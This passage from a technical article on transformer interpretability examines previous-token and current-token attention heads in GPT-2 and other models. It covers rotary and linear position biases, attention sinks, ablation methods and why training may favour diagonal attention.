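If attention scores rise by g with each position and the current token's penalty is large, the previous token gets about 1 − e^(−g) of the attention in a long text, which is 63% for g = 1 and 86% for g = 2.

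The diagonal test misses such heads because their matrix A has a negative diagonal. A combines two parts. The first, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), has a zero diagonal and produces scores that rise with position when the position vectors lie on a circle. The second lowers the score of matching tokens, which adds a negative diagonal. The head therefore fails the sign condition no matter how reliably it attends to the previous token.

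This mechanism also makes a positional head sensitive to content. If the same word occurs twice in a row, the head lowers the score of both copies, and its attention shifts away from the previous token.

L4H11, the strongest previous-token head in GPT-2 small, works differently. Its scores peak one position back, and its pattern barely changes when the model's position vectors are averaged in groups of ten. It appears to use information that earlier layers have added to the residual stream, including some from weaker previous-token heads. Such a head can compare a record of the previous token, stored in one set of directions, with each earlier token's own vector, stored in another. This comparison needs large off-diagonal entries in A, so the diagonal test barely detects it.

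### Rotary embeddings and distance penalties

Many newer language models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE) instead of adding position vectors. RoPE divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It then rotates every point by an angle proportional to the token's position. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. When a head takes the dot product of a query and a key, only the difference between their rotations matters:

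s_ij = (x_i W_Q) R_(i−j) (x_j W_K)ᵀ / √k,

where R_(i−j) is the rotation for a distance of i − j tokens. In effect, the head has a different query-key matrix, W_Q R_m W_Kᵀ, for every distance m. The product W_Q W_Kᵀ, which the diagonal test uses, is only the matrix for m = 0.

In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) describe how RoPE lets a head ignore content completely. Suppose every token has the same key, and every query is that key rotated by the angle RoPE uses for one position. Once RoPE is applied, each query lines up exactly with the key one position back. Without the extra rotation, it lines up with the key at the current token.

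A single pair of coordinates can't do this reliably. At 1 radian per token, a full turn takes 6.28 tokens, so the key seven positions back is only 0.28 radians out of line with a previous-token query and scores 0.96 times the maximum. In the language model Gemma 7B, the next pair turns by 0.93 radians per token and gives the same key only 0.76 times its maximum score. Adding more pairs weakens these unwanted matches further.

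Barbero and colleagues found a head in the last layer of Gemma 7B in which each token attends to itself, and one in the first layer in which each token attends to the previous token. Both heads rely mainly on the fastest-rotating pairs of dimensions. Most heads put more weight on the slowest pairs, which Barbero and colleagues suspect carry meaning because they change little when a token moves by a few positions. They found similar results in Llama 3.1 8B.

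RoPE does not automatically favour recent tokens, although researchers have often justified its use by saying that it makes attention decay with distance. Barbero and colleagues showed that if queries and keys are independent standard normal vectors, the expected attention score is zero at every distance. They also proved that for any query and any distance, some key produces the highest attention weight at that distance.

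The assumption that all keys are the same is nearly true in some heads. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) examines heads that attend a fixed number of positions back, which produces a diagonal line, or "slash", in the attention pattern. In these heads, queries and keys are nearly identical across tokens because the token embeddings lie roughly on a cone. RoPE therefore accounts for most of the variation in scores, with fast and medium-speed pairs reinforcing one another at particular distances. The paper proves that these conditions are enough to produce slash patterns. The patterns also persist on inputs unlike the training data.

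These heads are nearly the opposite of heads that match content, whose queries and keys must differ between tokens. They also don't require a strong diagonal in A. If a head only gives every token the same query and key, A has the form uᵀv for two row vectors u and v. Even if u and v are the same vector, with normally distributed entries, the diagonal ratio is only about π/2, or 1.6. A head with RoPE can therefore attend to the current token in any text with a ratio far below r = 8.

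*WavePrune* (2026) formally defines slash patterns. For a chosen distance Δ, nearly all tokens must put nearly all their attention on the token exactly Δ positions back. Two tolerances set how many tokens and how much attention count as "nearly all". Setting Δ = 0 describes a current-token head, and Δ = 1 a previous-token head. The definition covers only the attention pattern, so L0H5, which responds to copies, might still meet it on a text without repeated tokens.

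Press, Smith and Lewis introduced ALiBi ("attention with linear biases") in 2021. It favours recent tokens directly by subtracting m(i − j) from the score between tokens i and j, where m is a fixed slope for each head. In a model with eight heads, the slopes run from 1/2 down to 1/256. In a long text, if all content scores are equal, a head with a slope of 1/2 puts 39% of its weight on the current token and 24% on the previous one. A head with a slope of 1/256 spreads its attention over hundreds of tokens.

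This penalty can also break ties between copies. At a slope of 1/2, a copy ten positions back scores 5 points lower than the current token and gets less than 1% as much weight. The diagonal test can't detect this effect because the penalty is not part of A, so even a head with A equal to zero would favour the current token.

### Previous-token behaviour across several heads

The discussion so far treats each head as a unit, but heads in the same layer can share a mechanism. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model with RoPE into simpler parts, without assuming that each part belongs to one head. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents. It trains these so that only a few matter for any given input and removing the others leaves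 the output nearly unchanged, even when an adversary chooses which ones to remove.

Head L1H1 in layer 1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads in the layer also give that token substantial weight. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each spanning several heads. The interaction between the two raises attention scores most at short distances and has a weak or negative effect further back.

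Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent made no distinguishable difference. This experiment is stronger evidence than an attention pattern alone because it shows that the behaviour depends on that subcomponent.

The query subcomponent matters on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%. Because the pair is active on nearly every token, it cannot be matching particular words, so its effect on the scores must come mainly from the distance between tokens. This agrees with the explanation of slash patterns, in which queries and keys are almost the same for every token.

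The same query subcomponent also contributes to attention that depends on content. It interacts with a second key subcomponent that matters on only 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words. This interaction tends to be strongest at longer distances and directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. In L1H1, it seems to increase attention from boundary tokens to themselves. A head can therefore respond to both position and content through different pairs of subcomponents, and a label such as "previous-token head" describes only the larger effect.

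Spreading the behaviour over several heads may let the model copy more information about the previous token. Each head can read only a limited set of directions in the residual stream, and the heads in this layer read largely different ones. Bushnaq and colleagues call this evidence weak. They studied the behaviour in only one layer of one small model, so GPT-2's heads could share it to a different degree.

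### What previous-token heads contribute to induction

Previous-token heads help models continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, "B" is a good guess for the next token. Elhage and colleagues traced this behaviour to pairs of heads in different layers. A previous-token head first adds information about "A" to the residual stream of "B". When "A" occurs again, an induction head in a later layer matches the current token with that information, attends to "B" and makes the model more likely to predict it.

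Induction therefore needs one head that finds its target by position, followed by a second that finds its target by matching content. A head that attends only to the current token could not do either step.

Wang and colleagues found this arrangement in GPT-2 small. L2H2 and L4H11 had the largest effects on the keys of the induction heads, and both attend mainly to the previous token. On random tokens, they also had the two highest previous-token scores in the model. The induction heads L5H5 and L6H9 both attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current token and made the model more likely to predict it.

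In the sentence about Mary and John, the induction heads instead signal that "John" is a repeat and roughly where it occurred before. They do this by attending from the second "John" to the word after the first "John". Duplicate-token heads provide similar information by attending to the first "John" itself, and they don't need a previous-token head.

### Tests that would separate the two accounts

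Ordinary text is a poor test, because the current token is both the nearest token and the best match for itself. A useful experiment has to vary either position or content while holding the other fixed.

| Experiment | Prediction if the head matches content | Prediction if the head uses position |
|---|---|---|
| Add an earlier copy of the current token | the copy takes a share of the attention | little change |
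| Repeat one token throughout the text | attention becomes roughly even | attention stays on the current token |
| Give all tokens the same position vector, with no repeated tokens | attention stays on the current token | attention spreads out |
| Make an earlier state more similar to the current one | attention to the earlier state rises | little change |

Tests with repeated tokens should vary the distance between copies, for example from 2 to 500 tokens. Most existing results for GPT-2 small use copies exactly 100 tokens apart, so they can't show whether L0H1 responds to nearby copies. Xu's screen already measures attention to the current token, earlier copies, the previous token and the tokens two to five positions back. Reporting all of these scores for each head, instead of only the highest, would show how the head divides its attention.

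Position is easy to change in GPT-2's first layer because the position vectors are separate from the token embeddings. Researchers could give every token the same position vector, or shuffle the vectors among the tokens. The three Markov heads are all in this layer, so the result would not depend on earlier heads. L0H3 would be a useful comparison, since it attends strongly to the current token but hardly at all to copies of it. In later layers, researchers would have to change the position information in the vectors that reach the head, because earlier heads can recover the order of tokens from the causal mask even if the initial position vectors are changed. In a model with RoPE, rotating all queries and keys by the same angle is equivalent to giving every token the same position vector.

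For decision transformers, the similarity account makes a quantitative prediction. Take a recorded trajectory and replace the state five steps back with a mixture of the current state and random noise. If ρ is the resulting correlation between the two state vectors, then on average

ln(weight on current state / weight on earlier state) = (1 − ρ) tr(A)/√k.

This is a straight line when plotted against ρ, and it reaches zero when the states are identical. A head that attends only by position would give a flat line. In this version of the test, the time vectors have to be the same for both states, because different ones would lower the correlation. Restoring the original time vectors afterwards would show how much of the head's attention to the current state comes from them.

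The two accounts differ most when an agent returns to an earlier state. In a maze, an agent may reach the same junction twice, many steps apart. If a Markov head matches content and the time vectors are too weak to distinguish the two visits, the head will attend to the first visit as well as the current one. The same head would appear to ignore the past on a route that never revisits a state.

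## What does a head that reads only its own position compute?

A head that puts all its weight on the current token multiplies that token's vector by a fixed matrix. In general, leaving out bias terms, a head adds

o_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} p_ij x_j M, where M = W_V W_O,

to the residual stream of token i. If p_ii = 1, all the other weights are zero and the sum reduces to x_i M. The query and key weights no longer affect the result, and neither does softmax. What remains is a linear map that the head applies to each token separately, so it moves nothing between positions.

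The output-value matrix M has rank at most 64 in GPT-2 small, so at least 704 of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream don't affect its output. M can use the remaining dimensions in different ways. For example, if the token's residual vector is (2, 1, 0) and we ignore layer normalization, copying the first coordinate into the third changes the vector to (2, 1, 2), adding it to itself gives (4, 1, 0), and subtracting it from itself gives (0, 1, 0).

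Real heads only approach this limit. L0H3 gives the current token an average attention weight p_ii of 0.966. At that weight, raising the token's score with itself by a small amount ε raises its attention weight by p_ii(1 − p_ii)ε, or about 0.03ε, compared with 0.25ε at a weight of one half. Small changes in the input therefore barely change the attention pattern, so the head is close to linear in practice as well.

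### Folding a first-layer head into the embeddings

In layer 0, the current token's vector depends only on the token's type and position. A head that reads nothing else is equivalent to a lookup table with an entry for each combination of the two. If layer normalization rescales a token by about the same factor at every position, the table splits into one for token types and one for positions, like GPT-2's embeddings.

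One could then delete the head and add its table to the model. One would have to add the table's values after the layer's attention step, because the other heads in layer 0 read the original embeddings. The table would also have to be separate from the token embeddings, because GPT-2 reuses those to turn the final vector into predictions.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) treats the first layer of GPT-2 small similarly, defining an "effective embedding" that includes the output of the layer's MLP (the feed-forward network that follows attention) and depends only on the input token. Deleting the original token embedding from the residual stream just after this MLP lowered the model's loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. By that point, the first layer has apparently written the token information that later layers use in another form. L0H3's linear map could be part of this rewriting, but the effective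 embedding leaves out attention, so it does not measure the head's contribution.

The reduction also covers heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. On repeated random sequences, L0H5 puts 70% of its attention on an earlier copy, which has the same token embedding. Apart from layer normalization, reading that copy instead of the current token changes only the position part of the head's output. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that duplicate-token heads pass on the earlier token's position. A layer-0 head can therefore fail the test for current-token attention and still write almost the same information about the token itself as a current-token head would.

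### Reading one position is not ignoring the past

The lookup table description holds only in the first layer, because later vectors also contain what earlier heads have added. Suppose the text is "A B" and a previous-token head in layer 2 writes information about "A" into the residual stream at "B". A head in layer 4 that attends only to "B" then receives a vector with information about both tokens, so its output can depend on "A" even though its attention weight on "A" is zero.

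The head still moves nothing between positions, since an earlier head did that, but it can use information from anywhere in the text.

### Attention weight is not influence

A head with most of its weight on the current token can also have an output that depends mainly on other tokens. Each token contributes its attention weight times its transformed vector x_j M, and these vectors differ in length. Let the current token have a weight of 0.9 and a transformed vector of (1, 0), and let an earlier token have a weight of 0.1 and a transformed vector of (0, 20). The head's output is

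0.9 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 20) = (0.9, 2).

The earlier token contributes more than twice as much as the current one. At a self-weight of 90%, the two contribute equally when the earlier token's transformed vector is 9 times as long as the current token's. At L0H3's average self-weight, it would have to be about 28 times as long.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. Within a BERT head, the standard deviation of the transformed vectors' lengths averaged 22% of the mean. In the head with the most variation, the longest vector measured 12.66 and the shortest 0.96, a factor of 13. The example above is therefore possible but extreme for such a model, and a head with a self-weight of 90% will usually draw most of its output from its own position.

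Kobayashi and colleagues found that rarer words tend to have longer transformed vectors (rank correlation 0.75), while attention weights showed almost no relation to word frequency. If the same holds in GPT-2, a current-token head writes much less for "the" than for an unusual noun, even when it gives both the same attention weight. BERT's separator token, which marks the end of a passage, often receives very large weights, but its transformed vector is short, so attending to it adds little.

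Later evidence from whole models supports weighting attention by length. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) compared attention in Qwen2.5-0.5B with how sensitive the model's predictions were to small changes in each input token. Attention weighted by the length of what each head writes had an average rank correlation of 0.635 with this sensitivity, compared with 0.534 for plain attention. These figures combine all heads and all attending positions, so they don't measure any single current-token head separately.

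The head also adds its output to a residual stream that already holds the token's own vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, compared what an attention layer brings in from other tokens with what it preserves of the token itself. In BERT-base, the share from other tokens was 97.1% when calculated from attention weights alone, but 18.8% when the calculation included vector lengths, the residual connection and layer normalization. A current-token head therefore adds to the token's own share, which is already the larger one. However, "preserved" here means "derived from the same token", so that share includes vectors that the head has changed considerably.

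### Relaying information

The oldest proposal for what these heads do comes from Mareček and Rosa, who suggested in 2019 that diagonal heads in the first layer of their translation encoders might pass information about the word piece to higher layers. But the residual connection already does this without any head.

Yamagiwa and colleagues revived the idea after finding that L4H7 in GPT-2 small, one of their ten identity heads, acts as a hub. They used the Projection Kernel to measure the overlap between the directions that earlier heads write to and those that later heads read from. By this measure, L4H7's value weights matched the output weights of earlier heads better than any other head's did, and its output weights were the best match for the key weights of later heads. L4H7 therefore appears to read from directions that many earlier heads write to, and to write to directions that many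 later heads use to compute keys. They also found current-token heads with high hub scores in another language model, BLOOM-560M.

If M moved the information into new directions, a relay of this kind would do something that the residual stream cannot do alone. A later head that reads only the third coordinate gets nothing from (2, 1, 0) but gets 2 from (2, 1, 2). The relay head could also strengthen a faint signal relative to the rest of the vector.

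The evidence that L4H7 acts as a relay is still thin. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that information can also travel through the residual stream without passing through the head, and that further work must separate the two routes. The Projection Kernel does not measure how the head connects its input directions to its output directions, so it cannot show which information passes through. Their hub scores do not correct for a head's layer, even though the layer limits how many earlier and later heads it can match. L4H7's average weight on the current token is only 0.358, so nearly two thirds of its attention goes to other tokens. If those tokens have short transformed vectors, the head could still be mostly a relay, and measuring the vectors' lengths would settle this.

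### Switching a head off

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1 even when no token in the text is relevant. In that case, the head usually attends to a sink, a token whose transformed vector is close to zero. Attending to the current token also avoids bringing in irrelevant information, but the head then adds x_i M.

Súkeník and colleagues separate these cases with two definitions. A hard attention switch is a head that outputs zero for some tokens, while a soft attention switch may instead output the token's own vector. The definitions apply token by token, so a head can be off for one token and active for the next.

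They prove that, under certain conditions, only a sink can be a hard switch. In their setting, a head must output zero for "dormant" tokens and copy an earlier token for the others. Without a sink, a dormant token seems to have two ways to get a zero output. It could attend to several tokens whose transformed vectors cancel, or it could attend only to itself and have a transformed vector of zero. The second way fails because M transforms a token's vector the same way whichever token attends to it, so if M turned the vector into zero, no later token could copy anything from it. Cancellation is impossible if M preserves the dimensions that the token vectors span and those vectors are either linearly independent or all strictly on one side of some plane through the origin.

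Measurements on trained models support these conditions. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B, every token vector in the sample pointed away from the first token's vector, so they all lay on one side. The value vectors in these layers also spanned nearly all their available dimensions, except in GPT-2 on Python code with many repeated tokens.

A current-token head can therefore avoid moving information between tokens, but it usually can't avoid adding x_i M to the residual stream. The effect depends on whether the token benefits from that addition.

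Some researchers consider the extra term a defect. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026), a traffic-forecasting paper, treats extreme diagonal attention as unwanted self-copying and tries to reduce it by masking the diagonal, applying dropout to it, or subtracting a penalty from its scores.

Zhai (2026), in *Exclusive Self Attention*, makes a broader case against it. In a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, the output of attention tended to point in the same direction as the token's own value vector v_i. Since the residual connection already carries the token's information to the MLP, Zhai argues that attention should leave such processing to the MLP. The proposed change subtracts from each head's weighted average y_i the part that lies along v_i:

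z_i = y_i − (y_i · v_i) v_i / ‖v_i‖².

For a pure current-token head, y_i equals v_i, so z_i is zero. With this change, a head can therefore switch itself off by attending only to its own position, without a sink. Zhai trained models of three sizes with and without the change. It raised average accuracy on eight tests by 0.26 percentage points at 0.7 billion parameters, 1.03 at 1.3 billion and 1.36 at 2.7 billion. Language models evidently don't need heads that apply a linear map to the current token if they are trained without them. GPT-2 may still need such heads, because its other components developed alongside them. The subtraction also removes any part of other tokens' contributions that lies along v_i, so the gain may not come entirely from removing the current token's own contribution.

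### Keeping token vectors from becoming alike

When a head averages over several tokens, it can make their vectors more similar. If this happens in every layer, the model may lose the differences between tokens, a problem called oversmoothing. A head that attends only to the current token does no averaging, so it avoids this problem.

A two-token example shows the effect. Let the vectors be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let M be the identity matrix. With diagonal attention, the residual vectors become (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are still at right angles. With even attention, the second token receives (0.5, 0.5), so the vectors become (2, 0) and (0.5, 1.5), and their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.32. But if M is −½ times the identity, even attention pushes the vectors apart, to (0.5, 0) and (−0.25, 0.75), with a cosine similarity of −0.32.

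Súkeník and colleagues generalize this in a theorem about one attention step. They interpolate between diagonal and even attention and approximate the average cosine similarity between tokens. In the special case where M is c times the identity and the residual connection has strength β, more averaging raises the similarity if c is positive and lowers it if c is between −β and 0. The full theorem allows any M but assumes that tokens have positive similarity on average.

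Trained models are mostly in the first situation. Súkeník and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral 7B. About half the heads met the condition under which averaging makes tokens more alike, and few met the opposite condition. Replacing each head's attention pattern with even attention across tokens made the tokens substantially more similar in every model except GPT2-XL, where the difference was smaller.

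Diagonal attention therefore causes less oversmoothing than broad attention. Attending to a sink does too, so oversmoothing alone doesn't explain why a head would attend mainly to the current token.

### When is the diagonal cheaper than a sink?

Súkeník and colleagues compare the two patterns by the size of the weights they require. Training usually includes weight decay, which penalizes large weights, so training should favour the pattern that needs smaller weights if both solve the task.

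The relevant measure of the query-key matrix's size is the sum of its singular values. Suppose a text has T + 1 tokens whose vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If every token attends to the first one, they all share a target, so the matrix needs only one nonzero singular value, κ√(T + 1), where κ is the score margin that softmax needs. If every token attends to itself, each has a different target, so the matrix needs T + 1 singular values of κ. With 64 tokens, the sum is 8κ for attending to the first token and 64κ for each token attending to itself.

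The rest of the layer can offset this difference. If adding x_i M to the token is useful, the diagonal head already supplies it, while a model with a sink has to produce it in the MLP. If x_i M interferes, the sink is better even when it takes more resources.

Two theorems compare the total cost when the extra term is useful. In one task, some tokens must copy their immediate predecessor and dormant tokens must double their own vector. With suitable position vectors, the cost of the sink solution grows at most logarithmically with the text length T, while the cost of the best diagonal solution grows in proportion to T. Súkeník and colleagues tested this by training single transformer blocks with each pattern. Beyond 100 tokens, the cost grew roughly as T^0.09 for sinks and T^0.94 for diagonals. At those rates, a tenfold increase in length raises the cost by 23% for a sink and nearly ninefold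 for a diagonal.

The other task has C groups of similar dormant tokens. For each group, a collector token averages the earlier members, so the head must sometimes read these tokens and sometimes leave them alone. Let δ be the size of the differences within a group relative to the token vectors, r the number of dimensions these differences span, and r_eff a measure of how evenly they use those dimensions. The sink is cheaper if

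12κC/√d + 5(r + C) < κ r_eff / (δ²√d).

If C = 3, d = 100, κ = 10 and r = r_eff = 10, the left side is 101 and the right side is 10/δ². When the differences are a tenth the size of the token vectors, the right side is 1,000 and a sink needs smaller weights than a diagonal head. When they are half that size, the right side is 40 and the theorem no longer establishes which needs smaller weights. A diagonal head needs large weights when tokens barely differ because it has to separate each token from its near-duplicates, which a sink doesn't have to do.

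The diagonal should therefore do best when tokens are easy to distinguish, the text is short and each token has a use for x_i M. The theory does not yet prove that the diagonal ever has a lower cost than the sink. Súkeník and colleagues have an upper bound on the diagonal's cost, but their lower bound on the sink's cost is too weak to prove this, and they offer the stronger bound they need as a conjecture. Their proofs also cover only a single head with position vectors added to the tokens. With RoPE, the same query and key weights have to work for every pair of positions, and how much this adds to the cost is unknown.

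GPT-2 small is consistent with the theory in two ways. Its five strongest current-token heads are in layers 0 and 1, where different words still have largely separate vectors. And L0H5 fails to single out the current token when the text contains a near-duplicate of it, which is a high-cost case in the theory. Singling it out would make little difference in layer 0, because the near-duplicate provides the same content. This evidence is only suggestive, since GPT-2's training involved more than minimizing the cost of one layer.

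### Replacing attention with fixed patterns

If many heads always attend to the same relative positions, a model should lose little when those positions are fixed in advance. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested this in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, using base and large versions of three encoder models, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Their method, PAPA, averages each head's attention pattern over many texts and uses that average for every input. They froze the models' weights and trained a small classifier on top for each of six tasks.

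Scores fell by 8% on average, and by at most 20%, when all heads used fixed patterns. There was little or no loss when only the half of the heads that depended least on the input used them. About 90% of the fixed patterns were diagonal, meaning that each token attended mostly to itself or to neighbouring words, so these heads were not necessarily all current-token heads.

Hassid and colleagues also tried simpler patterns in every head of RoBERTa-base. The tasks were judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA), recognizing paraphrases (MRPC), classifying sentiment (SST-2), identifying logical entailment (MNLI), finding names (NER) and labelling parts of speech (POS). The maximum score on each task is 1.

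| Pattern in every head | CoLA | MRPC | SST-2 | MNLI | NER | POS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attention | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| The head's own average | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Weight declining with distance | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Current token only | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| No attention output | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

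Making every head read only the current token was no better than removing attention. The score for finding names rose from 0.55 to 0.77 when heads also read neighbouring tokens, and to 0.89 when each head used its own average attention pattern. Much of the value of a "diagonal" pattern therefore came from the neighbouring tokens.

The experiment forced all 144 heads onto the diagonal, including those whose output-value matrices had developed to process other tokens, so it does not show that the linear map of a real current-token head is useless. A fairer test would force only the heads that already attend to the diagonal, and their patterns would hardly change.

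The models also lost more on predicting masked words, the task most of them were trained for. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to the models' specialization in that task, because ELECTRA, which was trained on a different objective, lost less. Models with higher original scores tended to lose more from fixed patterns, so the 8% average may underestimate the reliance of stronger models on attention that varies with the input.

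*Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025) goes further and replaces a whole attention layer, including the weighted average, with one linear map that processes each token separately. It fits the map by least squares to the layer's inputs and outputs on sample texts. If every head in a layer read only its own position, this replacement would be exact, apart from layer normalization, because a sum of linear maps is itself linear. But a good fit would not prove that the heads were current-token heads. A layer of perfect sinks adds the same vector to every token, and the constant term in the fitted map could reproduce that too.

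### What an ablation tests

Researchers often judge a head's importance by setting its output to zero. For a current-token head, this removes x_i M. If the model gets worse, it was using that linear map, but the result does not show that the head's attention pattern mattered. If L0H3 were first replaced with a plain linear layer that computes x_i M, setting that layer's output to zero would do almost the same damage, even though the layer has no attention. The same ambiguity affects importance scores for whole heads, such as those Zhao and colleagues report for GPT2-DT.

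*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), which reports zeroing each of the 16 heads in a small transformer, warns that zeroing also gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. It suggests replacing the head's output with its mean or rescaling the result instead. Using the mean keeps any constant vector the head adds and removes only the part that varies, which for a current-token head is the part that depends on the token.

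To test whether it matters where a head attends, an experiment has to change the attention pattern while keeping M fixed. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes one way to do this, which is to replace the head's attention weights with equal weights on the current token and all earlier ones. In a current-token head, at the sixtieth token, this cuts the current token's weight from nearly 1 to 1/60 and also brings 59 other tokens into the average. If the model then performs worse, either change could be the cause.

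| Intervention on a current-token head | Effect on the linear map | Effect on the attention pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Set the output to zero | removes it | removes it |
| Replace the output with its mean | keeps only a constant | removes it |
| Use even attention | applies it to an average of many tokens | replaces it with an even one |
| Put all weight on the current token | keeps it | fixes it on the diagonal |

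Forcing all the weight onto the current token is the most informative comparison because it turns the head into exactly the linear map. If the model's loss is 3.00 normally, 3.01 with the weight forced onto the current token, and 3.20 with the head's output set to zero, then the map accounts for 0.19 of the 0.20 by which the head reduces the loss. The few percent of attention that normally goes to other tokens accounts for the other 0.01.

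This intervention is safest on one head at a time. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself in every head of every layer. In Llama 2 7B, the share of heads giving that position more than 30% of their attention on average rose from 0.7% to 84%, because later tokens had started to use it as a sink. The same happened in four other models, though less strongly in Mistral 7B, and the token's residual vector also became unusually large. Forcing many heads to read only their own position therefore changes attention elsewhere in the model, so the result no longer measures only the value of those heads' linear maps.

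L0H5 needs a separate comparison on texts with and without repeated tokens. Forcing the diagonal would barely change its attention pattern on text without repeats, but on text with repeats it would remove the head's attention to earlier copies while leaving the word's content in the output almost unchanged. Any additional loss on the repeated text would come mainly from missing information about where the earlier copy was.

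## Why does training produce these heads, and does fine-tuning remove them?

Nobody has established why GPT-2 develops Markov heads. Zhao and colleagues first credited GPT-2's training task, next-token prediction, but later found none of these heads in GPT-J, a larger model trained on the same task. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on control tasks left the diagonal ratios of its three Markov heads almost unchanged. Zhao and colleagues proposed a theorem to explain this, but it relies on an unrealistic assumption about how far each training step moves the weights.

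### GPT-2, CLIP and GPT-J

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, matches images with captions. Its text encoder is a transformer with a causal mask, like GPT-2, but it learned to give each caption a vector close to that of its image. Zhao and colleagues reported diagonal ratios from 1.67 to 7.49 for eight of its heads, so none of the eight is a Markov head at r = 8 or r = 20. In the 2024 version of their paper, they concluded that the training objective explains the difference from GPT-2. They argued that a model that predicts the next token has to give the current token more attention.

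The residual connection weakens this argument, because it carries the current token's vector forward even if no head attends to it. CLIP and GPT-2 also differ in more than their objective, since CLIP learned from captions of at most 77 tokens and GPT-2 learned from web pages in stretches of up to 1,024 tokens.

CLIP's heads also resemble GPT-2's more than the ratios suggest. Five of the eight have an all-positive diagonal, compared with five of the 12 in GPT-2's first layer. With random weights, even one such head would be extremely unlikely. This sign condition identified GPT-2's current-token heads better than the ratio did, so CLIP may have current-token heads too. Measuring its attention patterns would show whether it does.

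GPT-J is a 6-billion-parameter language model that EleutherAI released in 2021. It was trained to predict the next token but has no Markov heads, so next-token prediction is not enough to produce them. In the 2025 version, Zhao and colleagues therefore look to training data and model scale for an explanation. But GPT-J also differs from GPT-2 in two ways that affect the diagonal test.

### Rotary embeddings and wider heads

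According to its model card on Hugging Face, GPT-J is 4,096 wide and has heads of width 256. It applies RoPE to only 64 of each head's 256 dimensions. Writing "rot" for those 64 dimensions and "fix" for the other 192, the score for a distance of m tokens uses the matrix

W_Q,rot R_m W_K,rotᵀ + W_Q,fix W_K,fixᵀ.

This equals A only when m = 0. The raw query-key matrix therefore determines a token's score with itself but not its scores with other tokens, and attention depends on both.

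GPT-2 adds position information to the token vectors, so a head can use it only through A and the bias terms. A GPT-J head can get it from RoPE's rotation of the queries and keys. Barbero and colleagues proved that a head with RoPE can attend to the current token arbitrarily sharply, and that a head with no position encoding can't do this on every input. As shown earlier, a head that uses RoPE this way can have a diagonal ratio as low as 1.6.

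RoPE also helps heads that match content favor the current token over earlier copies of it. Suppose a head matches tokens equally well in all 64 rotated dimensions and ignores the rest. A copy of the current token ten positions back then gets only 66% of the current token's score, because the faster pairs of dimensions have rotated out of alignment. GPT-2 would need suitable position vectors to score the two copies differently.

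The ratio condition is easier to meet in GPT-J than in GPT-2, but the sign condition is harder. If the query and key weights were the same random matrix, the diagonal ratio would be about 20 for GPT-J's head width of 256 and 10 for GPT-2's width of 64. But a GPT-J head must have 4,096 positive diagonal entries instead of 768. If each entry independently had a 0.1% chance of being negative, a head would meet the sign condition 46% of the time in GPT-2 and less than 2% of the time in GPT-J.

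The absence of Markov heads in GPT-J therefore doesn't show that it lacks current-token heads. Xu found at least 11 current-token heads in Pythia 160M, which also uses RoPE and was trained on the same text as GPT-J, the Pile. Training on the Pile evidently doesn't prevent a model from developing these heads, though it could still affect their diagonal ratios.

Other public models could separate the explanations:

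| Model | Training task | Training text | Position information | Head width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | next token | web pages | learned vectors | 64 |
| CLIP text encoder | matching images | captions | learned vectors | 64 |
| GPT-J | next token | the Pile | rotary | 256 |
| GPT-2 XL | next token | web pages | learned vectors | 64 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | next token | the Pile | learned vectors | 64 |
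| Pythia 160M | next token | the Pile | rotary | 64 |

Compared with GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL differs mainly in size and GPT-Neo 125M mainly in training text. If both had Markov heads and Pythia 160M had none, position encoding would be the most likely cause.

### How training could make the diagonal positive

Training changes A by adjusting W_Q and W_K. Saponati and colleagues showed that the implied update to A is a weighted sum of outer products of token vectors, x_iᵀx_j, one for each pair of tokens. Entry (a, b) of each product is x_ia x_jb.

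When a token is paired with itself, the diagonal of the outer product contains squares. Suppose training raises the scores that the tokens (1, 2) and (1, −2) give themselves. The first adds a multiple of the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the second a multiple of the matrix with rows (1, −2) and (−2, 4). Together they add a multiple of

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 0 |
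| Row 2 | 0 | 8 |

The diagonal entries add up, while the others cancel.

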